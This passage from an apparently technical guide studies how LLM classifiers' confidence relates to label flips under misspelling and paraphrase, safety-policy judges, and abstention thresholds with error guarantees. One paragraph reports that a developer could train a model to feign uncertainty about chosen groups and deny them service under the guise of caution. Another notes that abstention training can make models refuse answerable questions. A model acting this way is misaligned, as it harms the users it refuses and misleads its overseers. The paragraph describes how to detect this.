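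In five of the six models, the lowest-confidence quarter of answers accounted for a smaller share of the flips when the edits were heavier. The margin model predicts this, because larger shifts can flip answers with larger margins. But for four of those five models, the confidence intervals for light and heavy edits overlap, so the decrease is only suggestive.

### How far the French result carries

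The analysis by quarter covers only answers that started out correct, so it leaves out about half of the flips. For Qwen3-8B, heavy edits changed 198 labels, of which 115 went from right to wrong, 55 from wrong to right, and 28 from one wrong label to another. Originally wrong answers flipped about twice as often as right ones (9.5% against 4.6%). An operator doesn't know which answers are right, so a count that sorted all answers by margin would be more useful.

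The quarters also mix the seven tasks. Qwen3-8B got about 91% of the reading comprehension questions right but only 56% of the review ratings, so its lowest-margin quarter probably contains a large share of the reviews. Some of the concentration of flips in that quarter may therefore come from differences between tasks. An operator who runs only one task may find flips less concentrated among that task's low-margin items.

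The "lowest quarter" also covers different confidence levels in different models. Under heavy edits, the correct answers that flipped lost an average of 3.8 units of margin in Gemma-3-27B, but only 0.9 in Qwen3-32B. Much of this difference comes from scale. Gemma-3-27B's scores are much further apart to begin with, and temperature scaling divides them by 2.4 to bring its confidence in line with its accuracy, but divides Qwen3-32B's by 0.8. After this correction, the losses are 1.6 and 1.1. If one model's margins and shifts are all twice as large as another's, the two models flip equally often, but the first has higher confidence. A confidence cut-off of 0.9 could therefore catch most of the unstable answers in one model and miss many in another.

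Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature constant for each model on unedited questions, then used it to rescale the model's confidence on edited ones. Calibration error fell for all six models, for instance from 16.6% to 3.1% for Gemma-3-27B under heavy edits. Constants fitted directly to edited text were almost the same. An operator may therefore not need a separate set of misspelt examples to calibrate a classifier.

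However, the overall error can hide problems at low confidence, where most flips occur. Before calibration, Qwen3-14B's answers in the 40–50% confidence range averaged about 46% confidence on both original and heavily edited questions. Their accuracy was 51% on the originals and 34% on the edited versions.

Running an automatic spelling checker first raised every model's accuracy on heavily edited questions, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, it corrected 83 wrong answers but made 52 right answers wrong. A spelling correction is itself an edit, so it can also change the model's answer.

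### Random variation also hits small margins

The French figures are raw flip rates with no repeat baseline subtracted, which matters because labels that change without any rewording also tend to have small margins. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested settings that providers use to run LLMs faster. Some of these settings should leave the output unchanged, yet they changed some graded answers, and 70% of those flips were on the tenth of items with the smallest margins. Margin predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.89, and it predicted flips equally well when the researchers only restarted the server or reordered the requests.

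Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, in eight bits, caused more flips. The AUROC dropped to 0.78 because some of these flips were on items with moderate margins, which again fits the idea that a larger disturbance can flip answers further from the decision boundary. But the test used long written answers, and an answer's length predicted flips almost as well as its margin (0.88). Small margins may therefore have partly reflected long answers, which isn't a problem for a classifier with one-word labels.

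A paraphrase study could separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation by measuring how often labels change when the same prompt runs again, then subtracting that rate within each margin group. If 10% of low-margin labels change under paraphrase and 8% change on a repeat run, most of the apparent concentration of flips in that group comes from run-to-run variation.

### Safety policies in different words

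Weng and colleagues reworded the instruction and kept the items the same. Their judges classified an AI agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, given a safety policy and a record of what the agent did. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways: restructuring its sentences, swapping words for synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Human annotators confirmed that the rewrites were equivalent to the original.

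The table gives the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite. The last column gives the share of a judge's flips under one of these equivalent rewrites that fell on cases human annotators found clear.

| Judge | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Repeat baseline | Share of flips on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 31% |
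| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 31% |

According to the paper's summary, equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the repeat baseline. That is the DeepSeek figure for moved exceptions, but the 10.4% for Gemini-3-Flash is higher.

The judges did respond to the policy's content. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe.

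The size of the wording effect depended on the policy. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest average excess of the four main judges (1.1%) to the largest (6.1%). An operator therefore can't assume that a judge steady under one policy will be steady under another.

### What the share of flips on clear cases shows

Weng and colleagues used the ASSEBench dataset, in which people labelled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard. They counted a case as clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. Under equivalent rewrites, between 18% and 43% of a judge's flips were on clear cases. Rewrites that moved the exceptions might have drawn attention to particular rules, so the researchers repeated the count for the four main judges without those rewrites and got 15% to 34%.

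These shares are close to what an even spread of flips would produce. Half of the ASSEBench cases in the test were clear by design. Of the five kinds of rewrite, three were equivalent and two deliberately changed the policy's strength or emphasis. If neither clarity nor the kind of rewrite made any difference, about half of three fifths of the flips, or 30%, would occur on clear cases with equivalent rewrites. The shares therefore don't show that clear cases flip more often than other cases, or less often.

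The excess flip rates are more informative. They were 2.7% on clear cases and 3.2% on all ASSEBench cases for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7% and 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether people found a case clear made little difference to how often rewording changed these judges' verdicts. Only about 10% of the full ASSEBench is ambiguous, so in its natural mix most flips would probably fall on clear cases.

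The repeat baseline matters here too. Rewording changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than running the identical prompt again, yet 31% of its flips fell into the clear, equivalent group. Weng and colleagues call such flips unreasonable. They are a problem for anyone relying on the verdicts, but wording probably didn't cause most of them. The share of unreasonable flips can also change over time. DeepSeek's fell from 43% to 29% when the researchers collected the data again, a drop they attribute to updates by the provider.

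### A case can be clear to people and close for the model

None of this directly contradicts the idea that flips fall on low-confidence answers, because the model can have low confidence on a case that is clear to people. Weng and colleagues based clarity on human labels and didn't sort the flips by the judges' label probabilities. A judge might misread an exception in the policy and give "safe" and "unsafe" nearly equal scores on a case that people find obvious. A flip on that case would be a mistake by human standards, but it would be consistent with the margin model.

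The judges also seemed to have trouble with different cases. For any two judges, fewer than one in five of the cases that flipped for at least one judge flipped for both. If the flips came from obvious ambiguity in the cases, the judges would probably have flipped on more of the same ones.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent refused a clearly illegal request. The judge wrongly called this unsafe under the original policy and did so again in all three repeats, but called it safe once the exceptions moved to the front. At temperature zero, even a margin of 0.5 usually gives the same label every time, so the repeats are weak evidence of high confidence. To test the margin model on cases like this, researchers would need to record the label probabilities before rewording the policy.

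### Confidence and flips under paraphrase

A few studies measure both confidence and flips under rewording that is closer to paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos's results partly fit the margin model. Ordinary paraphrases almost never flipped guard models' labels for replies scored as clearly safe, but often flipped those for replies with middling scores. However, labels for replies scored as clearly unsafe also flipped often, even though the models had assigned them with some confidence. This could be due to a general shift towards "safe" or to the small number of replies in that range.

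*ProSA* (2024) tested reworded prompts on commonsense multiple-choice questions. The more probability a model gave its chosen option, the less its performance depended on the prompt. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used confidence to predict flips on chest X-ray questions and report an AUROC of 0.82. They don't claim that the flip rate falls steadily as confidence rises.

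*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer across 16 open models. The study started from 200 multiple-choice medical questions and ten candidate paraphrases of each, filtered the paraphrases with a two-way entailment check and then an LLM, and had a clinical expert audit the results. The finding appears to conflict with the margin model, but that model relates flips to the starting confidence, not to how much the confidence changes. For example, if an answer flips from A with a confidence of 0.55 to B with a confidence of 0.55, the confidence hasn't changed, but its low starting value was still a correct warning.

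van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used agreement between repeated runs as the measure of confidence. Four models read personal dilemmas from an online forum and chose one of five verdicts about who was at fault. On a sample of 200 dilemmas, the researchers ran each model 15 times on the original text and calculated the entropy of its verdicts. Entropy correlated with the flip rate at between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the model. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves about half of the variation in flip rates unexplained.

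Repeated runs also can't rank answers that never vary. GPT-4.1's average entropy was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single different verdict in 15 runs gives an entropy of about 0.15, so at least 70% of the dilemmas must have had the same verdict in every run. Some of these may have had a margin just large enough to keep the verdict the same in all 15 runs, and others a much larger one, but the entropy is zero for both.

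Small changes, such as removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% range for how often the models disagreed with themselves. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. About 38% of the dilemmas kept their verdict under the small changes but flipped under a new point of view, so stability under light edits is weak evidence of stability under heavier rewriting. The retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary and came with different instructions, so the 24.3% reflects changes to both the item and the instruction.

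Stated confidence may be less useful than label probabilities or repeated runs. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), LLM judges stated a confidence between 70 and 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed when challenged. The paper concludes that these numbers can't identify unreliable verdicts, but the narrow range alone doesn't show this, because the reversed verdicts could still have the lowest scores within it. However, a rule to abstain below 70 would catch none of them.

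None of these studies combines label probabilities, carefully checked paraphrases of the item and a repeat baseline on an ordinary text classification task. The French study measures margins well but uses spelling errors rather than paraphrases, and the X-ray study uses paraphrases but also involves images. Flips are therefore likely to be more common at low confidence in text classifiers too, but how much more common is uncertain.

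### Stable, confident and wrong

A high-confidence answer could still be wrong even if every flip fell on a low-confidence answer. Yu and colleagues counted the wrong answers in which a model's uncalibrated confidence was at least 0.8. The first three columns give shares of all 3,360 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, original text | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8, original text | The same, heavy edits | Share of original errors with confidence of at least 0.8 |
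|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.6% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.3% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.6% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.1% | 17.7% | 18.0% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21.3% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 78% |

More than three quarters of Gemma-3-27B's errors were high-confidence, and heavy edits hardly changed the number of such errors. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence of many of these errors, but also that of correct answers.

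Qwen3-8B answered 875 of the original questions incorrectly, and it gave the same wrong answer to 792 of them after heavy edits. Comparing its answers to the two versions would reveal the 198 questions on which it changed its answer, but would miss those 792 errors.

Taking the majority result across several paraphrases doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Faghih and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4.1's original answers on TruthfulQA and found that 14.1% were graded incorrect for the original wordings and 14.9% for the majority. If most of the errors had been accidents of phrasing, a majority vote should have removed many of them. The similar totals suggest that wording wasn't the main cause, though the same questions may not have failed each time.

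The margin model explains why such errors persist. An item's margin has one part that stays the same across wordings and another that changes with the wording. Suppose a content filter doesn't recognise a coded insult, and its margin favours "safe" by 5 units on average, with s = 1. A rewording that keeps the code word then has about a 3 in 10 million chance of producing the correct label, and the filter's confidence in "safe" will be about 0.99. An operator can find errors like this by having people label a random sample of the confident answers, including those that never flipped.

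## How an abstention threshold trades coverage against error

A confidence threshold can't catch errors like the coded insult, which the filter labels safe with near certainty. When it does catch errors, it also withholds some correct labels. Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how reliably errors get lower confidence than correct labels, and on what happens to the withheld items.

### Coverage and selective error

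The rule has one setting, the threshold t, and the classifier answers if its confidence is at least t. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = items with confidence ≥ t / all items

selective error = wrong labels with confidence ≥ t / items with confidence ≥ t

Suppose a filter makes 1,000 decisions and people check all of them. The table sorts the decisions by confidence into five bands of 200. For each band, the last three columns show what happens if the filter answers only the cases in that band and the bands above it.

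| Confidence band | Errors in the band | Coverage | Selective error | Correct labels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 (1%) | 20% | 1.0% | 682 |
| Second | 6 (3%) | 40% | 2.0% | 488 |
| Third | 14 (7%) | 60% | 3.7% | 302 |
| Fourth | 36 (18%) | 80% | 7.3% | 138 |
| Lowest | 62 (31%) | 100% | 12.0% | 0 |

Withholding the lowest band cuts the error rate from 12% to 7.3%. It catches 62 errors and holds back 138 correct labels, or about two correct labels per error. Withholding the fourth band as well holds back between four and five correct labels for each extra error caught, and for the third band that ratio rises to 13.

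A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. Selective error is the risk when every mistake counts equally. The area under the curve is the average selective error across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Averaging the error at the five coverage levels in the table gives a rough estimate of 5.2%.

If the confidence scores were random, each band would contain about 24 errors, and the selective error would be about 12% at every level of coverage. Abstaining would lose labels without making the remaining ones more reliable. With a perfect ranking, all 120 errors would fall in the lowest band, and the remaining labels would contain no errors at 80% coverage.

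*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies the gap between a real classifier's curve and this ideal. Part of it comes from noisy data or a model too limited for the task, and part from confidence scores that rank items badly, a problem simple calibration can't fix.

### When abstaining is cheaper than answering

The curve shows what is possible but not which point to choose. A rule from 1957, named after C. K. Chow, sets the threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs d. If the leading label has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, or:

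p ≥ 1 − d

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as a mistake (d = 0.1), the classifier should answer when p, the probability that its most likely label is correct, is at least 0.9. With two labels, p is never below 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more. Because p already takes into account how common each label is, the threshold doesn't also depend on that, although Rabanser writes that it does.

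The next table applies the rule to the filter, using each band's measured error rate as 1 − p. Answering everything would cost 120.

| Cost of abstaining, d | Bands worth answering | Coverage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Top two | 40% | 8 + 30 = 38 |
| 0.1 | Top three | 60% | 22 + 40 = 62 |
| 0.2 | Top four | 80% | 58 + 40 = 98 |
| 0.4 | All | 100% | 120 |

Chow's rule depends on the error rate of the items next to the threshold, not on the average error rate. With d = 0.1, withholding the fourth band gives a loss of 20, while answering it gives a loss of 36 because 18% of its labels are wrong. An operator who looked only at the selective error at 80% coverage, which is 7.3%, might still choose to answer that band.

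### When one kind of mistake is worse

Missing a dangerous message may do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. Let p now be the probability that a message is unsafe. If a missed unsafe message costs M and a wrongly blocked safe one costs B, the expected costs are Mp for answering "safe", B(1 − p) for answering "unsafe", and d for abstaining. The cheapest choice is:

- "safe" if p ≤ d/M
- "unsafe" if p ≥ 1 − d/B
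- to abstain in between

Take M = 10, B = 1 and d = 0.2.

| Chance the message is unsafe | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "unsafe" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | "safe" |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Abstain |
| 30% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | "unsafe" |

The filter needs 98% confidence to answer "safe" but only 80% to answer "unsafe". A single threshold for both labels would either let too many dangerous messages through or send too many obvious violations to reviewers.

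If the penalty for abstaining is high enough, no value of p justifies abstaining, and the filter should always answer. With the other penalties unchanged, it should answer "unsafe" whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, even if "safe" is more likely, because "unsafe" then has the lower expected penalty.

### Choosing the threshold on labelled data

These rules require true probabilities, and a classifier's confidence may be far from the true probability that its answer is correct. An operator can avoid relying on calibration by choosing t on held-out data, meaning labelled items that were not used to write the prompt or adjust the confidence scores. The operator has people label a random sample of real inputs, sorts them by confidence, and lowers t as long as the error rate among items above it stays within the target.

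With a target of 5%, this procedure would let the filter answer the top three bands, where the selective error is 3.7%. Adding the fourth band would raise it to 7.3%. (With finer steps, the operator could accept part of the fourth band.)

However, the true error above the chosen threshold may exceed 5%. The number of errors in a sample varies by chance, and the search favours thresholds where the sample has fewer errors than expected. A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on the true error that is below the target.

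Suppose the operator fixes the threshold beforehand and finds k errors among n answered items. The upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would turn up with only a small probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

If there are no errors, this simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To claim an error rate of at most 5% with 95% assurance, the operator needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That takes 59 answered items with no errors, since 0.95ⁿ is 0.051 for 58 items and 0.048 for 59. At 60% coverage, the operator must label about 100 items to get 59 answered ones. A single error raises the requirement to 93 answered items. With no errors, a 1% target raises it to 299.

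The minimum sample size is 59, but most good classifiers would fail a test that small. A filter with a true selective error of 3.7% has only about an 11% chance of making no errors on 59 items. The next table gives the 95% upper bounds for the full sample of 1,000.

| Coverage | Selective error in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
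| 80% | 7.3% | 8.9% |

At 60% coverage, the bound is just above the 5% target, so the operator can guarantee the target only at 40% coverage. Ten times as many labelled items with the same error rates would lower the bound at 60% coverage to about 4.1%. Labelling more data can therefore let the operator guarantee the target at higher coverage without changing the classifier.

### Searching for a threshold without losing the guarantee

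Each bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. An operator who tries twenty thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to choose one that performed well by chance.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) solved this problem for image classifiers by limiting the number of thresholds tested and dividing δ among them. Their algorithm tests a middle threshold, moves up or down depending on whether the bound meets the target, and repeats. With 5,000 labelled images, it needs only 13 tests, so each test uses a thirteenth of δ.

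One test of the algorithm used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. For a target error of 1% and an assurance of 99.9%, the algorithm chose a threshold at which the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. This older result doesn't show what coverage a language model would reach, but the method works with any classifier that produces a confidence score.

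*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies such guarantees to LLM judges that choose the better of two responses. A judge errs when it disagrees with the human preference, or with the majority preference if several people labelled the pair. The method tests thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first one whose error bound exceeds the target.

This search does not need to divide δ, because it can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, very few items may clear the strictest threshold, which is tested first. For a target of 10% disagreement with 90% assurance, that first test needs at least 22 answered items, even if none is wrong. An operator should therefore start the search at a threshold that leaves enough answered items.

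Jung and colleagues also arranged the judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. The system abstains if GPT-4's confidence is too low as well. To estimate a judge's confidence, they prompt it several times with different example verdicts and average its label probabilities.

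They chose thresholds on 500 labelled pairs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The success rate below is the share of splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

| Method | Summaries, target 90%: coverage | Success | Chat responses, target 85%: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
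| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with an upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the judge's confidence at face value missed the target almost every time on chat responses. A threshold chosen on labelled data without a bound missed it about half the time, as expected, because it was set to meet the target exactly. With the bound, the threshold met the target slightly more often than the promised 90% of the time.

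The last row of the table also uses different judges, so the apparently small loss of coverage doesn't isolate the effect of adding a guaranteed bound. The models are old, and a current judge would have different coverage.

### When the data shift

The guarantee assumes that future items come from the same source as the labelled ones. If users send more hard messages and the filter has low confidence in them, coverage falls, and the operator can see that something has changed. A shift that doesn't change the filter's confidence is more dangerous. If new slang doubled the error rate in the filter's top three bands, the filter would still answer 60% of messages, but its selective error would rise from 3.7% to 7.3%.

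Confidence can become uninformative in this way even after modest changes, as it did for Qwen3-14B on the misspelt French questions. A new model version or a reworded instruction can also shift the confidence scores, so the operator should choose the threshold again after either change.

Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by choosing thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and applying them to responses from others. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for judging new chatbots, but the shift was mild because the users' requests came from the same collection and the judges stayed the same.

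An operator can check for a shift by regularly labelling a random sample of the answered items. Checking only the withheld items, which reviewers see anyway, would miss an increase in confident errors.

### Small gains among confident answers

A stricter threshold helps little when right and wrong answers both have very high confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave open models 22,267 short-answer factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They then took only the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and withheld the least certain of those.

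| Model | Answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Accuracy | After withholding 20% | After withholding 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5,537 | 74.6% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6,965 | 73.8% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Withholding a fifth of these answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 and 5.5 points. About a quarter of the answers were wrong, so a perfect ranking would have withheld nothing but errors and gained about 18.5 points. Confidence achieved about a sixth of that gain for Mistral-7B and less than a third for Qwen3-8B. (The paper also reports areas under the risk-coverage curve, but its value for random rejection with Mistral-7B is 0.508. A flat error of 25.4% should give 0.254, so the accuracies are the safer figures.)

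The 0.95 cut-off raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 41.6% on all the questions to about 75% on the answers it kept. However, it kept only about a quarter of the answers and excluded more than half of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that thresholds alone cannot separate true memories from invented ones, which is fair for answers that are already confident.

High-confidence errors have been attributed to instruction tuning and the further training that follows it. Before this training, Mistral-7B gave 97 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and afterwards it gave 1,366. Part of that increase reflects higher confidence overall, because confident correct answers also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%. A threshold that works for one version of a model may therefore let through far too many errors in the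 next.

The experiment used small models and written answers, so the gains may differ for a classifier choosing between two labels. But classifiers' confidence scores can also crowd near the top of the scale, as Gemma-4-31B's did in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. A risk-coverage curve on labelled data shows whether a stricter threshold would still help.

### Telling the model to abstain

An operator can add "unsure" to the permitted labels and tell the model when to use it, instead of applying an external threshold. This works even with services that return no probabilities.

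In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of 5.4 percentage points in accuracy.

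An outside threshold would probably have done much better. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's label probabilities on questions without the fifth option, which limits how many errors a threshold could let through. GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong, which gives about 231,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With an AUROC of 0.90, the wrong answer ranks above the right one in at most a tenth of these pairs, or about 23,100.

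If a threshold lets through 434 answers, as many as GPT-4o gave, and e of them are wrong, it withholds 203 + e right answers, all ranked below those e errors. This makes e × (203 + e) misranked pairs, which can't exceed 23,100, so e is at most 81. Accuracy would be at least 81%, compared with 69.1% when GPT-4o itself selected which questions to answer. This assumes that the AUROC, which seems to come from a separate set of questions, also holds for these 1,000.

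One reason for the difference is that the model's own cut-off is gradual. After temperature scaling, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The fitted curve implies that it still abstained about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answered about 27% of the time at 57%. An outside threshold treats all items with the same confidence alike. Adding the fifth option also changed GPT-4o's leading choice among the other four on 18% of the questions.

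The model does use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain, though. Researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% when they pushed confidence down most strongly to 7.0% when they pushed it up. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for label probabilities, so a model's own abstentions may depend on information that those probabilities don't capture.

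How often a model abstains depends on how the instruction to abstain is worded. The researchers also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. With the wording written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An operator who rewords such an instruction could therefore change coverage greatly by accident.

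Asking for caution can also withhold the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues told a model to say "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed 5.6% of the confident errors but also lost 34.8% of the confident correct answers, which is far worse than withholding answers at random. A threshold on entropy removed 4.8% of the errors and lost 3% of the correct answers, only slightly better than random. (The paper attributes the figure for lost correct answers to a Llama model in one place and a Qwen model in another.)

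Developers can also train a model to abstain, for instance by replacing its wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". Wen, Yao and colleagues report in their survey, *Know Your Limits*, that this improves abstention but can make models refuse questions they could have answered. The studies they review have conflicting results on whether the skill carries over to new subjects.

When label probabilities are available, applying a threshold to them outside the model is a better default than instructing the model to abstain. The operator can move the threshold to any point on the risk-coverage curve without running the model again, whereas each wording of an instruction gives a single point that the operator must measure separately.

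### What happens to the withheld items

Selective error excludes the withheld items, but someone still has to handle them. If the filter answers 80% of its 1,000 messages, it makes 58 errors. If reviewers labelled the other 200 perfectly, the whole system's error rate would be 5.8%. If they got 18% of those messages wrong, they would add 36 errors and raise the rate to 9.4%.

Reviewers probably make more mistakes on withheld items, because the items a classifier is unsure about are often ones that people disagree about too. Jung and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of chat responses. On pairs that the LLM judges answered, an average of 90% of the people agreed with the majority, compared with 82% on pairs that the judges withheld.

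The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, d, should therefore include the reviewers' mistakes as well as their time. If the time adds 0.05 and reviewers get 18% of such messages wrong, d is 0.23. The filter should then answer whenever its label has at least a 77% chance of being right, so it should answer messages in the fourth band after all, since 82% of its labels there are correct.

An operator can also set the threshold according to the number of reviewers available. At 10,000 messages a day and two minutes per review, withholding 20% requires 67 hours of review a day, or about nine full-time reviewers. With only five, the filter could withhold about 11%. Adjusting the threshold every day to match this capacity keeps the queue stable, but the selective error can then change as the messages get harder or easier.

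Passing items to a stronger model is cheaper. With a target of 80% agreement, Jung and colleagues' cascade answered 77.6% of the chat comparisons at 21.5% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-4. That cost doesn't include any human review of the remaining 22.4%.

Better confidence numbers can also cost more than they save. With a target of 85%, prompting each judge once gave 60.9% coverage at 0.66 times the price of a single GPT-4 run on every pair. Prompting each judge five times, with different examples, raised coverage to 63.2% but cost 2.85 times as much as that single run. The extra prompts would save money only if handling the additional 2.3% of items some other way cost more than the added prompting.

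A default action avoids both expenses, but in practice it labels the message. If the filter blocks every message for which its confidence is low, the operator should count each safe message blocked this way as an error.

### Unequal abstention across groups

A single threshold can affect groups of users very differently, for example if the model handles one dialect less well than another. The next table divides the same 1,000 decisions between two imaginary groups.

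| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the filter answers everything | 95 (11.9%) | 25 (12.5%) | 120 (12%) |
| Withheld at 80% overall coverage | 120 (15%) | 80 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors among answered items | 40 of 680 (5.9%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 58 of 800 (7.3%) |

Without a threshold, the filter has nearly the same error rate for both groups. Adding the threshold halves the error rate for group A but raises it for group B, because most of the errors in group B have high confidence and most of the labels withheld from it were correct. Members of group B also wait for a reviewer more than twice as often as members of group A. These differences don't appear in the overall figures, and a guarantee on the overall selective error would still hold.

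Separate thresholds can equalise either coverage or selective error between groups, but usually not both. Lowering the threshold for group B would shorten its queue but wouldn't remove the 18 confident errors. Raising the threshold might remove some of them but would withhold even more answers. A guarantee for group B would also need enough labelled items from that group, so an operator with few users in the group may have to sample them more heavily.

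Rabanser shows that a developer can create such differences on purpose by training a model to be artificially unsure about chosen groups while keeping its overall accuracy high. The developer could then deny those people service and present the refusals as caution. He proposes checking calibration on reference data, together with a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the model it claims to have run. The calibration check reveals artificial doubt when answers are right much more often than their confidence implies.

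## Using confidence or agreement across paraphrases to withhold unstable answers

A confidence threshold chosen to reduce errors may also reduce flips, because an answer with a small margin is more likely both to be wrong and to change with the wording. An operator can also test for flips directly by having a model reword each item, classifying every version, and withholding the label if the answers disagree. This test needs several runs per item instead of one, so it is worthwhile only if it finds problems that the confidence threshold misses.

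### One threshold for errors and flips

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the threshold on 861 yes/no questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, with about five paraphrases each. They had further trained their classifier, MedGemma-4B, on 2,000 questions from a different collection of X-rays. They used the method from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which rewards both accuracy and consistency. The training raised accuracy on the 861 questions from 78.7% to 91.4% and cut the any-flip rate from 74% to 13%.

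They read the scores for "Yes" and "No" at the first token of the answer and calculated the entropy of the two probabilities. The entropy from one run on the original question predicted which answers would flip (AUROC 0.82) and which were wrong (AUROC 0.86).

Withholding the 20% of answers with the highest entropy reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the any-flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts.

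| | All 861 questions | 689 answered | 172 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 74 (8.6%) | 23 (3.3%) | 51 (30%) |
| Questions that flip under at least one paraphrase | 104 (12.1%) | 39 (5.7%) | 65 (38%) |

The threshold caught about two thirds of the errors and a slightly smaller share of the flips. But about 70% of the withheld answers would have been right, so a radiologist would have to read two to three correctly answered X-rays for every error caught. Most of the withheld answers would not have flipped either.

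The baseline of 12.1% excludes paraphrases that use negation or change what the question asks, such as "Can you rule out X?" instead of "Is X present?". Including them raises it to 13.2%. The AUROC hardly changed, and Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the threshold works without a check on the paraphrases. However, they excluded 857 paraphrases, about one per question on average, and some of these should have reversed the answer. Excluding them lowered the number of questions that flipped only from 114 to 104, so the model probably often gave the same answer to opposite questions, which counts as stability in the flip rate.

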